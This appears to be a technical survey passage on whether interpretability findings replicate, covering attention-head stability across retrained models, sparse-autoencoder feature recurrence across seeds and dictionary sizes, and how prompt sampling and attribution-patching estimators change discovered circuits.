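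### Matching attention heads by what they attend to

An attention head produces an attention map for each text, which is a table of weights with one row for each token and one column for each token the head can attend to. The rows and columns mean the same thing in every model that splits text into the same tokens, so researchers can compare maps from two such models without first aligning the models' internal coordinates.

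Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, used this to compare heads across 1,210 retrained models in 26 configurations. Twenty-four configurations were small models covering every combination of depth (2, 4 or 8 layers), heads per layer (8 or 16), MLP layers (with or without) and training algorithm (Adam or AdamW). The other two were GPT-2 small trained with each algorithm. They trained each small configuration from 50 seeds and each version of GPT-2 small from five.

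For each architecture, they picked one model as the anchor and scored each of its heads as follows:

1. Run the anchor and another retrained model on the same 100 prompts. For each prompt, write the attention maps of two heads as two long lists of numbers and take the cosine between them.
2. Average this cosine over the prompts.
3. Repeat for every head in the same layer of the other model, and keep the highest average.
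4. Repeat for every other retrained model, and average the results.

The final number is the head's stability. It would be 1 if every retrained model had a head with an identical attention map in that layer. The matching head can have any index, because step 3 searches all the heads in the layer.

In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer and MLPs, Bali and colleagues found that the heads in the first layer had an average stability of about 1.0. The average fell to about 0.70 by layer 5 (counting from one) and rose again towards the end. Most of the deeper architectures had a similar dip. In the models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way up. Heads within a layer could differ a good deal in stability, so a middle layer might contain one head that recurred closely and several that did not.

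The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. Some of this is expected, because the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest layer averages, and a model with eight or twelve layers is more likely than one with two to have an unusually low average. The 12-layer models were also trained on different data from the rest, so the cleanest comparison is among models with 2, 4 and 8 layers. Each result describes a single anchor model, so it is unclear how much the profile would change with a different anchor.

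### How similar would unrelated heads look?

The stability score does not correct for chance similarity. Two attention maps can have a high cosine even if their heads share no function, because all the weights are positive or zero, each row adds up to one, and the first token can attend only to itself.

An example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose one head always attends to the first token and another spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens available to it. In a text of n tokens, the first map has a 1 at the start of each row, and the second has i entries of 1/i in row i. Write Hₙ for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The dot product of the two maps is Hₙ, and their lengths are √n and √Hₙ, so

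cosine = Hₙ / (√n × √Hₙ) = √(Hₙ/n).

The formula gives 0.68 for 5 tokens, 0.42 for 20 and 0.30 for 50. On a short prompt, then, the two heads score close to the 0.70 that Bali and colleagues found in the least stable layer, even though they do different things. Their main prompts had 15 to 80 tokens, for which the formula gives 0.47 down to 0.25. Keeping the best match out of 8 or 16 heads would raise the chance level further.

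When they cut the same 20 prompts to lengths between 5 and 50 words, stability fell sharply as the prompts got longer. They attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens. But by the formula, the similarity of unrelated heads also falls with length, so a falling chance level could explain some of the drop.

A related problem is that two heads that are off on most prompts would match almost perfectly, even if they do different things when on. Gurnee and colleagues report that heads often put all of their attention on the marker at the beginning of the text. For the median head in GPT-2 medium, the vector it copies from that marker is about 19 times smaller than the average for other tokens, so attending to the marker effectively turns the head off.

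One measurement by Bali and colleagues gives a rough idea of the chance level. They used the same cosine to compare each head with the other heads in its layer of the same model. These heads have no reason to correspond to one another. Their similarity was highest in the early and late layers and lowest in the middle, as stability was. Bali and colleagues interpret this to mean that middle-layer heads are the most distinctive. It also means that a good match is easiest to get by chance in the early and late layers, where they found the best matches.

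A correction could therefore change which layers look most stable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a late layer has a stability of 0.90 and a chance level of 0.80, while a middle layer has 0.70 and 0.30. The kappa-style correction gives the late layer 0.50 and the middle layer 0.57. A suitable chance level for each head would be its best match among the other heads in its layer. Bali and colleagues averaged over those heads instead of taking the best one, so their figures are too low to serve as the baseline.

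Comparing 1.3% with 0.70 doesn't show that heads recur better than neurons, because 1.3% is the share of neurons that pass a strict test, while 0.70 is an average of similarities with no baseline subtracted. A neuron with a correlation of 0.80 and a baseline of 0.35 has an excess of 0.45, which is too low to count as universal. A head with a cosine of 0.70 would count as fairly stable even if its baseline were 0.40, an excess of only 0.30.

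### Training choices and the importance of unstable heads

The chance level matters less when comparing two training methods on the same architecture and prompts. AdamW differs from Adam in how it applies weight decay, a small reduction in every weight at each training step. Bali and colleagues found that heads were clearly more stable with AdamW than with Adam in the 8- and 12-layer architectures with MLPs and in all the architectures without MLPs. The gain was small in shallow models with MLPs. Models trained with the two methods predicted text almost equally well.

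The researchers tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. In the 8-layer models, the correlation between query weight size and stability ranged from −0.03 to −0.84 depending on the architecture. AdamW also reduced the size of the heads' outputs, which fits the idea that unchecked growth makes heads diverge. But the comparison doesn't rule out that smaller weights could also make attention more even, and therefore more alike in every head. Either way, how well heads recur depends partly on how the model is trained, so a stability figure from one training method may not apply to another.

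An unstable head's failure to recur matters little if the head is unimportant, so Bali and colleagues zeroed each head of the anchor model in turn and measured how much worse the model predicted the 100 prompts. Within each layer, they then correlated this damage with the stability of the heads. The correlations tended to become more negative in later layers, meaning that unstable heads mattered more relative to stable ones there than in early layers. Bali and colleagues state this as a finding in the abstract, but in the body they describe the correlations in individual layers as small and somewhat noisy.

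With 8 heads in a layer, a correlation must be above about 0.71 or below about -0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, so noise of this kind is unsurprising. Zeroing one head at a time can also understate its importance if another head compensates, as backup name movers do in IOI. The safest conclusion is that instability is not evidence that a head is unimportant. It is still unknown whether the least stable heads are the most important.

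### When previous-token heads form, and where

Bali and colleagues compared every head with every other head in its layer. Trott instead followed one kind of head, which attends to the token just before the current one, through the training of 36 models. These were nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Trott ran each model on ten English stories at 16 checkpoints. In a sentence of n tokens, the score for head h was

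Rₕ = [Aₕ(2, 1) + Aₕ(3, 2) + … + Aₕ(n, n−1)] / (n − 1),

where Aₕ(i, j) is the attention from token i to token j. This is the average share of attention that the head gives to the previous token.

For each model, Trott recorded the highest previous-token attention score of any head at each checkpoint. This score rose steeply around step 1,000 of 143,000, after the model had seen about two billion tokens. The score curves of two models of the same size trained from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99.

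That number is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the correlation was already 0.95 between models of different sizes. Any two curves that start low, rise once and stay high will correlate strongly. But the correlation does depend on timing. If the attention of two models jumped suddenly from low to high, one at step 512 and the other at the next checkpoint, step 1,000, their curves would correlate at only about 0.87. If the rise were more gradual, the same delay would lower the correlation less. The result therefore suggests that the timing recurs to within about a factor of two, the spacing of the checkpoints in that part of training. All 36 models were trained on the same data, so the agreement might be weaker between models with different data or training schedules.

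The remaining differences varied systematically with model size. Larger models developed previous-token heads slightly earlier, their curves rose more steeply, and their best heads ended up giving more attention to the previous token.

The layer in which these heads formed was less consistent. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, they tended to appear in either layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, so a claim that they form in layer 3 would be false for some of the retrained models. The location was still far from random, because if the layer were random in each of nine models, all nine would fall within a single pair of neighbouring layers only about once in 4,000 tries.

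Across the four model sizes, Trott found only limited consistency in position, with some evidence that previous-token attention peaked in the middle layers and was lower in later ones. When Trott divided attention to the previous token by attention to the current token, the position results changed but the timing results stayed essentially the same.

Other studies also find that matching components tend to be at a similar depth, but not always in the same layer. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the best match for every neuron in GPT-2 medium, even where that match was weak, and found that it tended to be at a similar depth in the other model. When Bali and colleagues repeated their head comparison and allowed matches from any layer, the best match for most heads was still in the same layer, but matches for middle-layer heads often came from neighbouring layers. They also made a two-dimensional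 map of heads from all their architectures, placing heads close together if their outputs separate the prompts in similar ways. Heads clustered by relative depth, regardless of how many layers their model had, but this is only a visual impression, with no measure of how strong the clustering is.

Some heads with more complicated functions may move further. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), Rivière and Trott studied heads that help a model identify the intended meaning of an ambiguous word, such as whether "bank" refers to a river or to money. Biderman and colleagues report that Rivière and Trott found that the layers of the heads most responsible for this varied between seeds. If the heads moved by only one layer in a 12-layer model, the result would still be compatible with a claim that they appear at roughly the same depth.

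### Induction heads and recurring roles

The best-known recurring head is the induction head, which continues sequences that have already appeared in the text. Much of the evidence comes from models of different sizes, but it also bears on retraining because these models start from different random weights. A role that appears in all of them has survived a new start as well as the larger change in size. Biderman and colleagues report that these heads form suddenly, early in training. In-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, improves at the same time.

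Trott suggests two reasons why induction heads recur so reliably. First, their job is defined directly in terms of the tokens a model reads, and copying earlier sequences is an obvious way to get better at predicting the next token. Second, the same operation can work on more abstract patterns, which makes it useful for many tasks. The first reason also applies to previous-token heads, which induction heads need to know what came before each earlier token. By contrast, researchers define roles such as "decides the sense of an ambiguous word" in terms of human concepts, and training may not lead every model to dedicate a head to that role.

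A recurring head's contribution to the model's behaviour can still change. Biderman and colleagues cite later work in which in-context learning sometimes lasted for only part of training, and models relied less on induction heads for a task as they stored it in their weights. Induction heads could therefore be present in every model without being responsible for in-context learning.

A claim about a role is also easier to satisfy than a claim about a particular head. Any of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small could make the statement "this model has a previous-token head" true. The number of heads that fill the role can change between seeds, as it did when He and colleagues looked for the smallest set that could control IOI in Pythia-160m. Trott's measure covers only where the heads attend. A head could attend mostly to the previous token and copy something useless from it, so showing that the role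 recurs would require ablating or patching the heads in each seed.

These results suggest that a retrained Pythia model will have a head that attends mainly to the previous token, that this head will probably not be in the last layers, and that it will form after about two billion tokens of training. They give no basis for predicting the head's index and only a weak basis for predicting its exact layer. They support even weaker predictions about a typical neuron. Its closest counterpart in the retrained model will probably be at a similar depth, but is unlikely to respond to text similarly enough to count as the same neuron.

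## Do sparse-autoencoder features recur when the autoencoder is retrained?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from random weights, so retraining it on the same language model can produce different features. Changing only the SAE's random seed shows how much a feature depends on the SAE. This is a milder test than moving an SAE from one retrained language model to another. *Features of SAEs are universal* found that such transfer fails badly without further adjustment.

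### How an SAE learns its features

An SAE takes an activation vector h from the language model and computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The encoder turns h into a list z of feature activations, which is usually much longer than h. The function σ makes these activations non-negative and sets most of them to zero. The decoder rebuilds h as a weighted sum of the columns of W_dec. Column i is the direction of feature i, and row i of W_enc largely determines which inputs activate it, so each feature has both a decoder direction and an encoder direction.

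Training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + αR(z),

where R is a penalty that favours sparse activations and α sets its weight. The original design uses ReLU for σ, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the activations. A TopK SAE needs no penalty, because its σ keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Researchers usually judge the result by explained variance, the share of the variation in h that ĥ reproduces.

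The features, like neurons, are numbered arbitrarily. The loss also has many local minima, so two training runs can produce dictionaries that differ in more than the order of their features.

### How many features two SAEs share

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160m. Both SAEs received the same eight billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random seed. Paulo and Belrose then paired the features one-to-one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

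By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. On an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, a model about 50 times larger, two SAEs with about 131,000 features each shared only 30%. Most of the features that failed did so by a wide margin. In Pythia-160m, the cosine similarities formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of pairs with little in common.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160m. On average, about 35% of one SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same independent 42% chance of a match in each other SAE, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would be unmatched. Some features must therefore recur often and others almost never.

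An unmatched feature can still have a clear meaning. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description predicted where the feature was active with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had an alignment of 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the other SAE might never have found the Supreme Court feature.

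SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty shared more features across training runs than TopK SAEs did, even at the same level of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies of GPT-2 found more than 90% of features shared, but those studies used ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries.

### Ninety-six SAEs on one layer of GPT-2

With two SAEs, a feature either has a match or doesn't. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96, enough to estimate how often each feature recurs. All 96 were TopK SAEs with 16,384 features and k = 64, trained on the residual stream after layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They received the same billion tokens in the same order. One SAE served as the anchor, and each of its features i got a reappearance rate

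p̂ᵢ = (number of the other SAEs with a match for feature i) / 95,

where a match needs only a decoder cosine of at least 0.7.

The average rate was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues classed 52% of features as stable (a rate of at least 0.95) and 10% as unstable (at most 0.05). Elsewhere the paper reports 45% and 8% for the same nominal settings, so the shares are uncertain by several percentage points.

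Most features therefore recur almost always or almost never, but at least a third fall in between. For the average recurrence rate across all features to be 0.75, these in-between features must average about 0.6. When one of them recurs after a retraining, that is weak evidence that it will recur after the next.

Unstable features also respond to substrings more often than stable ones do, and to phrases less often. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe each feature from examples of text that activates it. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. A typical unstable feature responds to words that begin with "Tor", and a typical stable one to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Using only the descriptions, GPT-5 classified features as stable or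 unstable with 88% accuracy on a balanced set of 100. An analyst with a single SAE can therefore make a reasonable guess about which of its features would recur.

As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. In GPT-2, the share also depended on depth, falling from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10.

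### Do the unstable features matter?

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by masking features (setting their activations to zero before the decoder rebuilds h). They measured how much explained variance fell and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when the masked reconstruction replaced its residual stream.

Unstable features are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate, the researchers masked four unstable features for every stable one. At these average rates, the masked unstable features would have about 1.6 times as many activations as the stable ones. Masking the unstable features still did much less damage on both measures.

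A typical activation of an unstable feature therefore contributes less than a typical activation of a stable one, probably because stable features more often have very large activations. But these contributions are averaged over ordinary text, so an unstable feature could still be essential for some narrow behaviour, such as spelling a particular surname. Testing this would require ablating the feature on text where that behaviour occurs.

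### Two dictionaries for one plane

A feature can fail to recur because the new SAE has missed something, or because it has divided the same information differently. An invented example shows how the second case arises. Suppose a model encodes the time of year as an angle in a plane, with January at 0° and each later month 30° further round. Write u(θ) for the vector of length 1 at angle θ. Two SAEs learn these dictionaries:

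- A: u(0°), u(120°) and u(240°), which are January, May and September
- B: u(60°), u(180°) and u(300°), which are March, July and November

Each dictionary can represent every month exactly, using no more than two active features. Dictionary B represents March with one feature, while A adds two:

u(60°) = u(0°) + u(120°).

January is the reverse case. Dictionary A needs one feature and B needs two, because u(0°) = u(60°) + u(300°).

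The closest directions in the two dictionaries are 60° apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no feature meets the 0.7 threshold for a match. One analyst would report a January feature and the other a March feature, and neither claim would replicate. But both dictionaries span the same plane, so the claim that the model encodes the time of year in that plane would replicate.

If all months appear equally often in the text, the two dictionaries are equally accurate and equally sparse, so the training objective favors neither. If only January, May and September appear, dictionary A represents each month with one active feature where B needs two, and a sparse SAE should learn A every time it is trained. Whether features recur therefore depends partly on whether the activations cluster around particular directions.

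Gerasimov and colleagues tested the same idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Features in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, although SAEs from different seeds agreed on the plane itself far better than chance.

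The unstable features of GPT-2 resemble the features in the plane, but less closely. They spread over fewer dimensions than an equal number of stable features, with an effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions a set of directions uses) of 65% of the stream's 768 dimensions, compared with 81% for the stable features. The main directions of one SAE's unstable features also accounted for another SAE's unstable features almost as well as for its own. Much of this agreement would be expected by chance, because 65% of 768 is about 500 dimensions, and even a random 500-dimensional subspace captures about 65% of the variance of any set of directions.

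Better evidence comes from a classifier that Gerasimov and colleagues trained to recognise one SAE's unstable features from their directions. It worked almost as well on SAEs from other seeds, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for labelling every feature unstable. So the unstable features occupy a recognisable region that recurs across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues add that the artificial data show how such a region could arise, but not that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

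### Why 30% and 0.75 are not comparable

The average reappearance rate is the share of one SAE's features that have a match in another, averaged over the other SAEs. This is nearly the same measure as the shares that Paulo and Belrose report, but almost all the settings are different. Two more studies widen the range of results. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports an average rather than a share. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applies Paulo and Belrose's rule to a smaller model. All the results in the table are for TopK SAEs.

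| Study | Source of activations | Features | What counts as a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | about 131,000 | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 30% shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160m, MLP | 32,768 | Same rule | 42% shared |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70m, residual stream | 16,384 | Same rule | Under 2% shared |
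| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 small, residual stream | 16,384 | Decoder cosine at least 0.7 | 75% matched on average |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160m, residual stream | 16,384 | One-to-one pairs, no threshold | Average cosine 0.80 |

The matching rule can greatly change how many features count as recurring. In a trial on images of handwritten digits, Jedryszek and Crook found that 48% of features had a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7% passed Paulo and Belrose's rule. That rule is strict because it also requires the encoder directions to match. Its one-to-one requirement is probably not responsible, since it hardly changed the matches in GPT-2.

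The two main studies are most comparable on Pythia-160m with 32,768 features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 53 to 57% of features were stable, depending on the layer, so any two of their SAEs must share at least half of their features by the decoder rule. Paulo and Belrose found that 42% were shared. The results are much closer when the model and dictionary size are the same, and the remaining difference could come from the matching rule and the choice of MLP or residual stream.

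The average of 0.80 that Song and colleagues report doesn't mean that 80% of features recur. They chose the settings for each type of SAE that gave the highest agreement between runs, so their figure is closer to the best achievable agreement than to typical agreement. Their measure also ignores the sign of the cosine. In the time-of-year example, January and July point in exactly opposite directions, so the two dictionaries would get a perfect score despite having no feature in common. Exact opposites should be rare in real dictionaries, though.

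Song and colleagues also disagree with the other studies about which SAEs are most consistent. They rank TopK above ReLU with an L1 penalty, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues, like Paulo and Belrose, found the reverse. In GPT-2, 81% of ReLU features were stable compared with 52% for TopK at similar sparsity, although the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance (0.83 against 0.89). The disagreement may have arisen because Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs had many rarely active features that matched poorly, which lowered their average.

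Rare features recur less reliably in TopK SAEs too. Song and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.51 for features active on at most 2.4 of every million tokens, and 0.96 for the most frequent ones. A single figure for a whole dictionary is therefore a poor guide to how well a particular feature will recur.

### Dictionary size

Leask and colleagues (2025) found that a larger dictionary changes features as well as adding new ones, and that a second SAE can break features down into more specific ones. They concluded that SAEs do not find a unique set of basic features, or "canonical units". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "bank" feature that splits into "investment bank" and "river bank". In another common pattern, called absorption, a feature for words that start with S fails to activate on "short" because a more specific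 feature for "short" activates instead.

A claim such as "the model has a feature for banks" may therefore fail to replicate in a larger SAE even if the model's representation of banks is unchanged. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of differences between SAEs trained with different seeds, because absorption gets worse with longer training and with fewer active features, yet both changes made their SAEs more alike.

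They also found that larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features. The results of Gerasimov and colleagues are more mixed. When they enlarged the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the share of stable features fell in seven of nine combinations of model and layer, though two of those drops were smaller than two percentage points. The share fell from 68% to 51% at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B and from 51% to 32% at layer 7 of Pythia-160m, but rose from 42% to 63% at layer 4 of Pythia-160m.

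Experiments with artificial data suggest why there is no simple trend. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 features to represent 80 true ones, nearly all the true features had a close match (an average cosine of 0.95), but features from two runs matched less closely (0.77). With spare capacity, several learned features can fit the same true feature, and different runs learn different ones. Agreement between runs was lower still, at 0.60, when an SAE had 80 features for 800 true ones, because it had to leave most of them out. Real text may produce both problems in one dictionary, with too many features for common concepts and too few for rare ones.

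Song and colleagues also give conditions under which a TopK SAE must learn the same dictionary every time. The data must include enough varied combinations of features, the reconstruction must be perfect, and no two different sets of k or fewer active features, with any positive or negative weights, may produce the same vector. The time-of-year dictionaries break the last condition, since u(0°) + u(120°) = −u(240°). Real SAEs break at least the perfect-reconstruction condition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that their features will recur.

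### Training data and shared starting points

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and the matching rule of Paulo and Belrose. With more training data, the share of features that matched the reference rose from 2% to 17% to 29% for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, and from 28% to 41% to 47% for ReLU SAEs.

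Reconstruction quality improved much sooner and was already close to the reference's at 25 million tokens, so good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has learned the features that more data would produce. A feature can also have a partner without closely matching it. The encoder and decoder pairings gave the same partner for 67% of BatchTopK features at 5 million tokens, but most of these pairs had low cosine similarity. In one ReLU example with moderate alignment, a feature for medical words was paired with one that responded to mathematical expressions and code.

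Even the 29% may be too high as an estimate for SAEs with different tool seeds. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries (2,782, for example). With thousands of features in each dictionary, that would be extremely unlikely unless the SAEs had the same starting weights. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. Its developers used one tool seed for every SAE, so matches between SAEs from neighbouring layers may partly reflect their shared starting weights.

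There is less evidence on how the kind of training text affects recurrence. Citing earlier work, *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* describes SAEs as highly dependent on their training dataset. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cho and colleagues, in which SAEs trained with different seeds agreed better when the language model itself had generated the training text.

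### Comparisons with random baselines

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the usual quality scores show that an SAE has learned anything meaningful. They gave each feature a random decoder direction and kept it close to that direction during training (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). They compared these restricted SAEs with ordinary ones on Gemma 2 2B. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12.

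| Score | Ordinary SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Editing a fact through features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted SAEs scored nearly as well as ordinary ones on most metrics. Two restricted SAEs trained with different seeds would start from unrelated directions and stay near them, so they would probably share few features, although Korznikov and colleagues did not test this. High scores are therefore weak evidence that features will recur.

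Seeds may matter so much because an SAE can apparently learn to reconstruct activations well by making small changes to whatever directions it starts with. In one ordinary SAE from the same study, explained variance had reached 0.82 after a tenth of the training, close to its final 0.86, while most decoder directions were still near their random starting points.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and repeated the test across seeds. The share of stable features fell sharply, so recurrence distinguished the trained model from the random one, unlike the scores for automatic feature descriptions, which could still be high for the random model. Because the random model also received text, this result helps to rule out that features recur only because the SAEs all receive the same text.

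### Attempts to make features recur

Jedryszek and Crook added an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, to the loss of TopK SAEs. On Pythia-70m, the share of features that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty eliminated about 90% of the features, and the 35% is a share of those that survived. In one setting, 1,699 of 16,384 features survived. Thirty-five per cent of 1,699 is about 600, compared with at most 330 for 2% of the full dictionary, so the number of recurring features rose much less than the percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that training a smaller dictionary would have largely the same effect, but they did not try it.

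Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the features of several SAEs trained with different seeds, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest by how often they reappeared. They initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 features that reappeared most often and trained it briefly. Most of these features recur, which is expected because they were selected for recurring. The useful result is that the new SAE still explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE and did about as well on standard tests. A stronger test of recurrence would be to build two pooled dictionaries from separate sets of seeds and measure how well they match.

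Other changes to training had larger drawbacks. When Gerasimov and colleagues changed the loss to give more weight to directions in which the activations vary little, fewer features were unstable, but explained variance fell substantially. Choosing ReLU over TopK involves a similar trade-off.

These methods all measure success by the directions of the features. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes also checking whether ablating the matched feature has the same effect on the model's output as ablating the original. In DINOv2, a vision model, the share of matched pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. Passing such a test is more relevant to claims about what a feature does than a high cosine similarity is.

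### Tracing a feature back to an attention head

Even when the SAE stays fixed, which part of the model appears to produce a feature can depend on the method used to find it. In an informal experiment, an independent researcher trained a TopK SAE with 16,384 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Feature 15,289 was active when a word or phrase occurred for the second time. To find its source, the researcher ablated the layer's attention heads one at a time and measured how the feature's activation changed.

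Zero ablation of head 3 reduced the feature's activation by 57%, far more than for any other head the researcher reported. Mean ablation of the same head increased it by 7%. The largest change under mean ablation was a 14% increase, from head 2, so that method did not show that any head drives the feature. The drop under zero ablation may come only from the loss of head 3's average output. But the mean-ablation result could also mean that several heads can each produce the feature, as with the backup name movers in IOI. These results therefore don't establish that head 3 drives the feature. The evidence was more consistent for another feature, 14,740, whose activation fell by about 30% when head 6 was ablated with either method.

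The researcher also retrained the SAE with two more seeds. The feature numbers changed, but each dictionary had a feature with the same description among the five that responded most selectively to repetition. The 20 most selective features had an average score of 0.79, close to the 0.78 for a Gemma Scope SAE of the same layer. The recurring description suggests that retrained SAEs reliably include some feature for repetition, at least in this layer. The similar averages are weaker evidence, because two dictionaries could have the same average without sharing any features.

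## Does one model yield the same circuit when the data or the estimator changes?

The circuit that researchers find depends on which prompts they use, how they score each edge and how many edges they keep, even though circuit discovery has no random seed of its own. Méloux and colleagues therefore treat a circuit as a statistical estimate with a margin of error.

### From edge scores to a circuit

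Most automated methods follow the same three steps:

1. Score every edge on every prompt.
2. Average each edge's scores over the dataset.
3. Keep the edges whose averages are furthest from zero.

The exact score of an edge e, S(e, x, x′), is its activation patching effect: the change in the output on a clean prompt x when this one edge carries its activation from the corrupted prompt, Mₑ(x′), instead of its usual one, Mₑ(x). The quantity of interest is the average of S over all possible prompts for the task, μₑ. Researchers have only n pairs of prompts, so they estimate it by

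μ̂ₑ = [S(e, x₁, x′₁) + … + S(e, xₙ, x′ₙ)] / n.

Drawing a new sample of prompts changes only the estimate μ̂ₑ, but corrupting the prompts in a different way changes μₑ itself, so two circuits found with different corruptions may both be correct, each for its own corruption. Averaging can also hide an edge's effect. An edge that raises the output by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest has an average effect of zero.

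### Approximating the effect of an edge

Edge attribution patching (EAP) is attribution patching applied to edges:

S_EAP = (Mₑ(x′) − Mₑ(x)) · ∇Y,

where ∇Y is the gradient of the output score at the clean prompt. EAP goes wrong when the output has stopped responding to an activation. Suppose the output equals an activation a until a reaches 1, and stays at 1 from then on. If a is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers the output by 1. But the gradient at a = 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0. The variant with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over many points on a straight line between the two prompts' input vectors. If a falls steadily along that line, the average gradient is 0.5 and the score is (0 − 2) × 0.5 = −1, which is correct.

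EAP's error depends mostly on what happens after the edge. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as ½δᵀHδ plus smaller terms, where δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. This term measures how much the gradient changes during the patch. For neurons, they found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). An analyst therefore can't tell whether a score is reliable by looking at the neuron alone. Adding the missing term takes one more backward pass, and a five-step version reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) points out that even accurate scores for single parts do not guarantee a faithful circuit. Parts can have different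 effects when patched together than when patched alone, as the backup name movers in IOI do.

### How much scores vary between prompts

Méloux and colleagues computed the exact score of every edge in GPT-2 small on two tasks, IOI and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, the model has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was typically about half the edge's mean score. With EAP, it was often larger than the mean.

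Averaging over n prompts divides this spread by √n, so the spread alone does not make circuits unstable. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the average score is about 3% of the mean if the standard deviation equals the mean, and 1.6% if the standard deviation is half the mean.

The same numbers give a rough limit on what a better estimator could achieve. Raising the standard deviation from half the mean to the full mean quadruples the variance. If EAP's errors are unrelated to the true effects and average to zero, they account for three quarters of the variance, and removing them would help as much as having four times as many prompts. The real gain is probably smaller, because EAP also tends to underestimate effects, which raises the ratio of standard deviation to mean without adding noise. The rest of the spread comes from real differences in how much an edge matters from prompt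 to prompt.

### How a cut-off turns small changes into different circuits

Small errors in the averages matter most in the last step. Suppose a model has three heads, P, Q and R, each with one edge from the input and one to the output. Researchers keep the four edges with the highest average scores, then remove any edge that is not on a complete path from input to output. The scores below are invented.

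| Edge | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input → P | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| P → output | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Input → Q | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Q → output | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Input → R | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| R → output | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Heads in the circuit | P and Q | P and R | P |

Every score in datasets 2 and 3 is within 0.02 of its value in dataset 1, and the scores in datasets 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.98. Yet the circuits from datasets 1 and 2 share only two of their six distinct edges, a Jaccard index of 0.33. In dataset 3, the four highest-scoring edges include one into Q and one out of R. Neither is on a complete path, so the clean-up step removes both and leaves only P.

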